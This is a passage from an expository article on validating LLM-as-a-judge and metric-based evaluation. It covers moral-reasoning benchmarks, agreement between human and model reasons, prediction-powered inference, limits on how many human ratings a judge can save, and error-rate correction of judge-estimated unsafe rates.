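|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
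| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

According to the paper, the models can produce most of the considerations the philosophers thought relevant but do not include them all in one answer. The paper also argues that omitting a consideration is not necessarily a fault, because good moral reasoning organises the considerations that matter instead of listing as many as possible.

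The small models' results complicate this reading. LLaMA 3.1 8B's rubrics covered more of the human criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although its open-ended responses scored 18 points lower. Listing considerations may be easy even for weak models, or the judge may be lenient with long lists, which offer many chances of a match. The original validation tested the judge on responses, not on rubrics. Comparing each human rubric with a model's rubric for a different scenario would help test for leniency, because a reliable judge should find few matches.

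A second comparison, across 100 scenarios and 11 models, found 5,748 considerations that appeared only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. The paper counted a consideration only if a measure of text similarity and GPT-5.4 agreed on whose rubrics it was unique to. The 2.26 ratio of models' to philosophers' unique considerations is conservative, because the paper chose scenarios where the philosophers seemed to have the most unique points. A larger number of considerations does not mean better ones, though, and the philosophers may have left some out because they were minor.

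The most important criticism for validation is about how the human criteria are written. The paper found that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's own requirement of generality, and that rewriting them to comply raised model scores by 18.4 points on average. It also paired human and model criteria that made the same or a closely related point, scored both on the same response, and found that the human version was met less often.

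The 18-point increase is several times larger than the sampling error in the judge's validation. But a more general criterion is easier to meet, so scores would rise even if the original wording had been reasonable. The increase shows that absolute scores depend heavily on wording, and that a score of 70% does not mean a model has mastered 70% of good moral reasoning. A leaderboard could still be useful if the rewriting raised all models' scores about equally. It would be useful to compare the order of the models before and after the rewriting, and then ask philosophers which version better matches their own ranking of the responses.

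To make its rubrics fair, *MoReBench* recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, had a second expert review every rubric, and tested the finished rubrics on 30 scenarios. For each scenario, experts wrote a weak, a middling and a strong argument for a randomly assigned conclusion, and the three levels received significantly different scores. This is good evidence that the rubrics can detect large differences in quality, at least in arguments written by people.

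Other experts then wrote strong arguments for the opposite conclusions. These averaged 0.55, compared with 0.53 for the first set of strong arguments, which was not a significant difference (P = 0.56). The builders infer that the rubrics do not favour one conclusion over another, but this test could hardly have shown such a bias. Suppose one rubric gives extra points for reporting the medicine data honestly and another for bending the rules in a different emergency. Because the conclusions were assigned at random, the favoured one is equally likely to be in either set, so the two averages would be about equal however strong the biases were. A better test would compare the score gap between the opposing arguments within each scenario with the usual gap between two strong arguments for the same conclusion.

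Length raises a similar question, because longer texts have more chances to meet criteria. The builders therefore publish a second score that divides by length. On the ordinary score, the smallest model was best in three of the five model families compared, and the mid-sized one was best in the other two. On the length-corrected score, the largest was best in four. Both scores use the same labels from the same judge, so agreement on those labels cannot show which ranking is right. Answering that would require people to rank whole responses, with instructions on whether brevity should count.

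### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge can also agree with people about which responses are acceptable while relying on different considerations. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts and reasons that people and models gave for 500 short moral cases. The cases came from ETHICS, an older benchmark, with 100 from each of five areas of moral judgement. Three people from a pool of five judged each case.

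Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of cases, with an interval of about three points either way. Overall agreement can obscure a complete failure in one area. Gemma 12B, a smaller model, matched 78.5% of verdicts overall but only 50.5%, about chance level, when judging which of two options produced more welfare.

To give their reasons, raters and models could select several principles from a list of ten, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises and showing respect. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap as the number of principles that both selected, divided by the number that at least one selected. If one selects avoiding harm and honesty, and the other selects avoiding harm and showing respect, the overlap is one third.

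| Average overlap in principles | Everyday wrongdoing | Duties and excuses |
|---|---|---|
| Between two people | 0.420 | 0.265 |
| Between a person and a model | 0.350 | 0.235 |
| Between two leading models | 0.687 | 0.478 |

The overlap between people and models is low, but only slightly lower than the overlap between two people. With at most 100 cases in each column, the gap of 0.03 for duties and excuses could easily be due to chance. The models agree strongly with each other, which suggests that adding more language models to a panel of judges may make the panel look reliable without bringing its reasons any closer to people's.

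Some differences between the reasons given by people and models were too large to dismiss so easily. In one case, someone is asked about paying at a toll booth and replies that they don't have to because they stole the car. All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across the cases about excuses, people likewise chose "irrelevant" most often (38%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" most often (57%). People also mentioned promise-keeping more often than the models did.

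Machidon and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, that the five raters shared a broadly Central European background, and that no single reason was the correct one. They argue that matching verdicts is weak evidence of matching reasons. Claude and Gemini matched people's verdicts almost equally well, yet Gemini's pattern of reasons was considerably further from people's.

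An automatic judge and a human rater can agree for different reasons, which becomes a problem when those reasons lead to different verdicts. A judge that reacts to disrespect and a person who cares about broken promises will agree on a rude betrayal but may disagree about a polite one. If the validation sample contains only rude betrayals, the judge will pass, and adding more of them will only narrow the confidence interval around a misleading agreement figure. Benchmark builders who know which considerations their judge tends to overrate can include scenarios where those considerations and others point to different verdicts, and report agreement on those scenarios separately.

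## Using a metric alongside human ratings

Most validation studies use human ratings only to accept or reject a metric. The benchmark then reports metric scores alone, including any errors the metric makes. The builders can instead have people keep rating a random sample of the responses, and use the metric to make the estimate from their ratings more precise. This approach, which Angelopoulos and colleagues named prediction-powered inference in 2023, needs no acceptance threshold, so even a metric whose validation was inconclusive can be useful.

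### Correcting the metric with a rated sample

Two models, A and B, each answer 1,000 scenarios. The metric scores all the answers, and people rate both answers to 100 randomly chosen scenarios. On those 100, A leads by an average of 3 points in the human ratings and 7 in the metric's scores. On the other 900, A leads by 6 in the metric's scores. Since the metric overestimated A's lead by 4 points on the rated scenarios, the builders subtract 4 from 6 and estimate a lead of 2 points.

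To write this in general form, let $d_j$ be A's human score minus B's on scenario *j*, and $f_j$ the same difference in metric scores. With *L* rated and *U* unrated scenarios, the estimate is

$$\hat\delta=\lambda\bar f_U+\left(\bar d_L-\lambda\bar f_L\right)=\bar d_L+\lambda\left(\bar f_U-\bar f_L\right)$$

where the bars are averages over the rated or unrated scenarios. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the metric. It was 1 in the example. A weight of 0 would give the human estimate of 3 points, and a weight of 0.5 would give 2.5.

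The second form shows why a biased metric doesn't bias the result. If the rated scenarios are a random sample, the metric's average difference is the same on rated and unrated scenarios, apart from chance. A bias towards A raises both averages equally, so it cancels. The remaining gap between the averages reflects which scenarios were sampled, and here it suggests that the 100 rated scenarios happened to suit A slightly better than the rest.

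It is essential to choose the scenarios that people rate at random. If a judge overrates A by 8 points on hard dilemmas and is accurate on easy ones, people who rate only easy ones will find nothing to correct. Some scenarios can have a higher chance of selection than others, but the builders must know each one's chance and weight the ratings accordingly, as Kim does. Arawjo adds that, to compare models, people must rate every model's answer to each selected scenario. The method can correct scores only towards the raters' average, which includes any bias the raters share.

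### How many ratings the metric is worth

For a fixed weight, the variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\delta)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{L}-\frac{2\lambda}{L}\operatorname{Cov}(d,f)+\lambda^2\left(\frac{1}{L}+\frac{1}{U}\right)\operatorname{Var}(f)$$

The first term is the variance with human ratings alone. The second is what the metric removes, and the third is the noise it adds. The total is lowest at

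$$\lambda^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(d,f)}{(1+L/U)\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

and putting this weight into the formula gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\delta)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{L}\left(1-r^2\,\frac{U}{L+U}\right)$$

where *r* is the Pearson correlation between the human and metric differences across scenarios. Dividing *L* by the factor in brackets gives the number of rated scenarios that a study without the metric would need for the same precision. For 100 rated scenarios, the equivalent numbers are:

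| Correlation *r* | 100 unrated | 900 unrated | Unlimited unrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 105 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 114 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 132 | 179 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 168 | 369 | 526 |

The gain depends on the square of the correlation, so a moderate correlation helps little. More metric scores can't make up for a weak metric. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 900 unrated scenarios to an unlimited number adds the equivalent of only four human ratings.

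### Results on six translation datasets

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on WMT data from 2022 to 2024. Each of the six datasets has 11 to 17 translation systems and human scores for every translation, so the researchers could treat the full data as ground truth. In each of 1,000 trials, they revealed the human scores for 20 to 200 passages and hid them for another 800.

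Intervals computed from the metric alone were narrow but misleading. With the GPT-4-based metric GEMBA, only about 30% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference between two systems. Combining GEMBA with the revealed human scores brought coverage close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those from the human scores alone.

A test based on the normal approximation is unsuitable for small rated samples. In simulations with 20 rated passages, it found a false difference in 7% to 12% of trials instead of 5%, mainly because it estimated the variances and the covariance from so few ratings. A permutation test kept the rate at about 5%. This test first centres the metric differences on zero. Then, for each passage, it either reverses the signs of both the human and metric differences or leaves both unchanged. It assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically,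 and it has somewhat less power.

The researchers also propose ranking metrics by how many human ratings they save. Their saving ratio is the squared correlation *r*² averaged over all pairs of systems. A ratio of 0.15 means that, with plenty of unrated passages, a study needs about 15% fewer ratings. This can differ greatly from the metric's agreement with people at the model level, as these English–German results show, with ranks among 31 metrics in brackets:

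| Metric | Soft pairwise accuracy | Saving ratio |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-20 | 0.848 (1) | 0.091 (10) |
| MetricX, XL version | 0.819 (6) | 0.155 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 0.810 (7) | 0.140 (3) |
| YiSi-1 | 0.800 (9) | 0.038 (18) |
| BLEU | 0.708 (27) | 0.013 (30) |

COMET-20 separates whole systems best because averaging over 1,315 passages removes most of its errors. The saving ratio depends on single passages, where those errors remain. It also doesn't depend on the sign of the correlation, so a metric that ranks translations backwards can save ratings too. Gao, Sicilia and Shi therefore warn against reading the ratio as a measure of agreement. Across metrics, its correlation with the number of ratings saved in resampled studies was between 0.86 and 0.99, so it does predict real savings. When English–German metrics were compared by saving ratio, 412 of the 465 pairs differed significantly, compared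 with 306 for soft pairwise accuracy.

The savings were modest. On the five datasets from 2022 and 2023, the best metric's ratio was between 0.09 and 0.19, so 100 ratings used with the metric were worth at most about 123 without it. One reason is that metrics track the difference in quality between two translations less well than the quality of a single translation. Averaged over metrics and systems, the correlation was 0.17 to 0.25 for differences and 0.27 to 0.43 for single scores. Benchmark builders who take *r* from a study of single responses will therefore probably overestimate how many ratings the metric saves when they compare models.

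Comparing systems on the same passages is still worthwhile. Even when the metric was used, having separate passages for each system raised the variance by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

### High agreement doesn't remove the need for correction

High agreement with people, which researchers often cite to justify using a judge alone, does not prevent false positives. In Arawjo's simulations of five-point scales, for most agreement measures, tests on uncorrected judge scores produced the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a judge that agrees closely with people can still score one model slightly too high, and its scores contain so little noise that even a small bias becomes statistically significant. For yes-or-no labels, higher kappas reduced the risk, but the false positive rate was still about 37% in one setting with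 a kappa of 0.81.

A demonstration with synthetic data shows the opposite mistake, in which the judge misses a real improvement. A student adds rules for plain writing to an AI system and compares 60 outputs from before and after. The new outputs are better but shorter, and the judge gives longer outputs higher scores. It scores the new outputs 0.08 points lower on average, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98, even though its agreement with human ratings is 0.83. After people rate both versions of 15 outputs, the corrected estimate is a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32, compared with a simulated gain of 1.5.

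### Choosing the number of human ratings

Kim starts from *n\**, the number of ratings a study would need for its target power if it used people alone. If the metric scores *N* responses in total, solving Kim's variance equation for the number of human ratings gives

$$n=\frac{n^*(1-r^2)}{1-r^2n^*/N}$$

In Kim's example, *r*² is 0.70 and a study would need 200 human ratings without the metric. It would need 65 with 2,000 metric scores, or 93 with 400. Scoring more responses with the metric cannot reduce the number below *n\**(1 − *r*²), which is 60 here. If *r*² were 0.15, about the best saving ratio for English–German, the study would need 173 human ratings with 2,000 metric scores.

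The formula requires a value for *r*², which a small pilot can't estimate well. If 30 rated scenarios show a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73, so the metric could save anywhere from 3% to 53% of the ratings. Kim recommends planning with a low value or trying a range of values.

People can also rate more of the responses for which the metric is weaker. Suppose 1,000 responses are split evenly between two kinds, with an *r*² of 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Under Kim's best plan, people would rate 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, 94 in total, to match 200 human ratings. Rating the same share of each kind would take about 102. The saving reached 12.9% with *r*² values of 0.8 and 0.1, but was just over 2% with 0.6 and 0.3.

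Arawjo recommends combining people and a judge only if *r*² is at least 0.4, the level at which the method made the human sample as informative as one about 1.5 times as large. Below 0.2, Arawjo considers a judge too poor to use. By that rule, none of the metrics would have been worth using to compare systems on the five translation datasets. Kim, by contrast, holds that even a modest *r*² reduces the number of human ratings needed. Which advice is better depends on how much work the metric requires. If its scores already exist, saving 15% of several hundred expert ratings is worth a few lines of code, but that saving may not justify building a judge.

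With very few ratings, errors in estimating the weight can cancel a small gain. Arawjo advises rating at least 30 items for each model, and evalstats doesn't report corrected results for fewer than 15.

### Noisy raters and capable models limit the gain

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) got similar results with an earlier version of the method in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. It cut the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13% for summaries and answers to questions. They attributed the small savings to weak metrics and disagreement between raters.

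Rater noise limits how much even a perfect metric can help, because no metric can predict a rater's random errors. If the reliability of a single rater is 0.4, as in the earlier example, a metric that reproduces the true scores exactly has an *r*² of only 0.4 with single ratings. Combining it with 100 ratings gives at most the precision of 167 ratings alone. The good metric from that example, with a true correlation of 0.8, gives the precision of 134. Chaganty and colleagues found that changing the rating task can reduce the noise. When people edited a summary to improve it instead of scoring it, and the amount of editing served as the score, the variance between raters fell to about a third of what it was with ratings. But each edited summary cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating.

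Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a second limit for yes-or-no scores such as "safe" and "unsafe". If the judge agrees with people on at least half of the responses, but that share is no larger than the share the tested model gets right, *r*² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human ratings needed. No other unbiased method that uses only the human and judge labels can do better.

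For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 prompts safely and a judge mislabels 100 of the answers. At best, the judge flags all 100 unsafe answers and wrongly flags 100 safe ones. Half of its flags are then wrong, *r*² is 0.44, and 100 human ratings combined with the judge are at most as informative as 180 human ratings alone. If the judge instead misses 50 unsafe answers and wrongly flags 50 safe ones, *r*² is 0.20 and the equivalent is at most 125 ratings. As models become safer, judges have to become more accurate to stay equally useful. For a model that is safe 99% of the time, a judge must label more than 99% of its answers correctly to save more than half of the ratings.

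High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human ratings needed. For the model that answers 90% of prompts safely, a judge that flags 10% of the answers at random gives the correct overall rate and agrees with people on 82% of answers, but its labels don't help reduce the variance.

In tests on exam questions and chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues found gains above a factor of two only when strong models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels helped, but the gain stayed below two when the tested model was stronger than the judge. These tests used models from 2024 and earlier, but the mathematical limit also applies to newer models. The limit is higher if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the tested model, which could happen if spotting a bad answer is much easier than avoiding one. With half as many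 mistakes, the largest possible gain is a factor of four. The limit also applies when cheap crowd ratings stand in for expert ones.

### When a biased metric beats a small human study

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to be useful. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) compared how often people and metrics pick the better of two translation systems, after correcting for noise in the human judgements used as ground truth. Metrics did better than people when there were few human judgements and when the systems were close in quality.

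For example, if two models truly differ by 2 points and their human score differences have a standard deviation of 30 points across scenarios, a study with 50 rated scenarios picks the better model about 68% of the time. A metric that picks correctly for 80% of such pairs does better, and a human study needs about 160 scenarios to match it. If metric and human score differences have a correlation of 0.5, adding metric scores for 950 unrated scenarios raises the 50-scenario study's accuracy to only 71%.

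The metric's advantage holds only for picking a winner. Users can't tell which 20% of pairs it gets wrong, and scoring more scenarios will narrow the intervals without correcting those mistakes. That risk may be acceptable for a developer choosing between two drafts of a prompt. A published safety comparison needs an interval that accurately reflects the uncertainty, and if that interval is too wide to separate the models, the builders need more human ratings.

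### Correcting yes-or-no rates by the judge's error rates

For yes-or-no labels, there is an older correction that doesn't need the rated responses to be a random sample of the ones being measured. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language models a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Let $q_1$ be the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags, $q_0$ the share of safe responses that it passes, and *p* the share of all responses that it flags. If θ is the true share of unsafe responses, then

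$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

A judge that flags 90% of unsafe responses and 5% of safe ones might flag 8% of a model's responses. The formula gives a true unsafe rate of 3.5%, so more than half of the flagged responses are safe. The judge's two kinds of error balance when a third of the responses are unsafe. Above that, the judge underestimates the unsafe rate because it misses more unsafe responses than it wrongly flags.

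The builders estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from responses that people have labelled, and the uncertainty in these estimates can be large. With *n* responses labelled only by the judge, and $m_0$ safe and $m_1$ unsafe ones labelled by both, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

The table compares the methods for this judge, with 200 human labels and 1,000 responses that only the judge has labelled.

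| Method | Standard error of the 3.5% rate |
|---|---|
| 200 random human labels alone | 1.3 points |
| The same labels with prediction-powered inference | 1.1 points |
| Error rates from 100 safe and 100 unsafe responses | 2.7 points |
| Error rates from 190 safe and 10 unsafe responses | 2.1 points |

When unsafe responses are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, so labelling more safe responses helps. Lee and colleagues suggest running a pilot with about ten responses of each kind, then calculating the best split. Even with a good split, human labels on a random sample, used without the judge, give a better estimate here. The error-rate formula doesn't use the share of unsafe responses among the human labels, which is the most useful information in a random sample.

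Error-rate correction is useful when the labelled data isn't a random sample, for instance when it deliberately includes extra unsafe responses. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared it with a method that learns how judge scores correspond to human ones. The learned method was more precise when the labelled and unlabelled data had the same mix of good and bad responses. When the mix differed, its estimates were off by up to 0.14 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the average bias of error-rate correction stayed below 0.007. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that error-rate correction fails when $q_0+q_1=1$, because the judge's flags then carry no information.

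The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for the labelled responses and the new ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several models without justification. Suppose two models each give unsafe responses 5% of the time, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of the first model's safe responses and 7% of the second's. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 5.0% and 7.2%, and having the judge label more responses only makes this false difference look more certain. The paper recommends reporting how much $q_0+q_1-1$ differs between the models, with a confidence interval. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, a modest remaining bias can produce a false winner.
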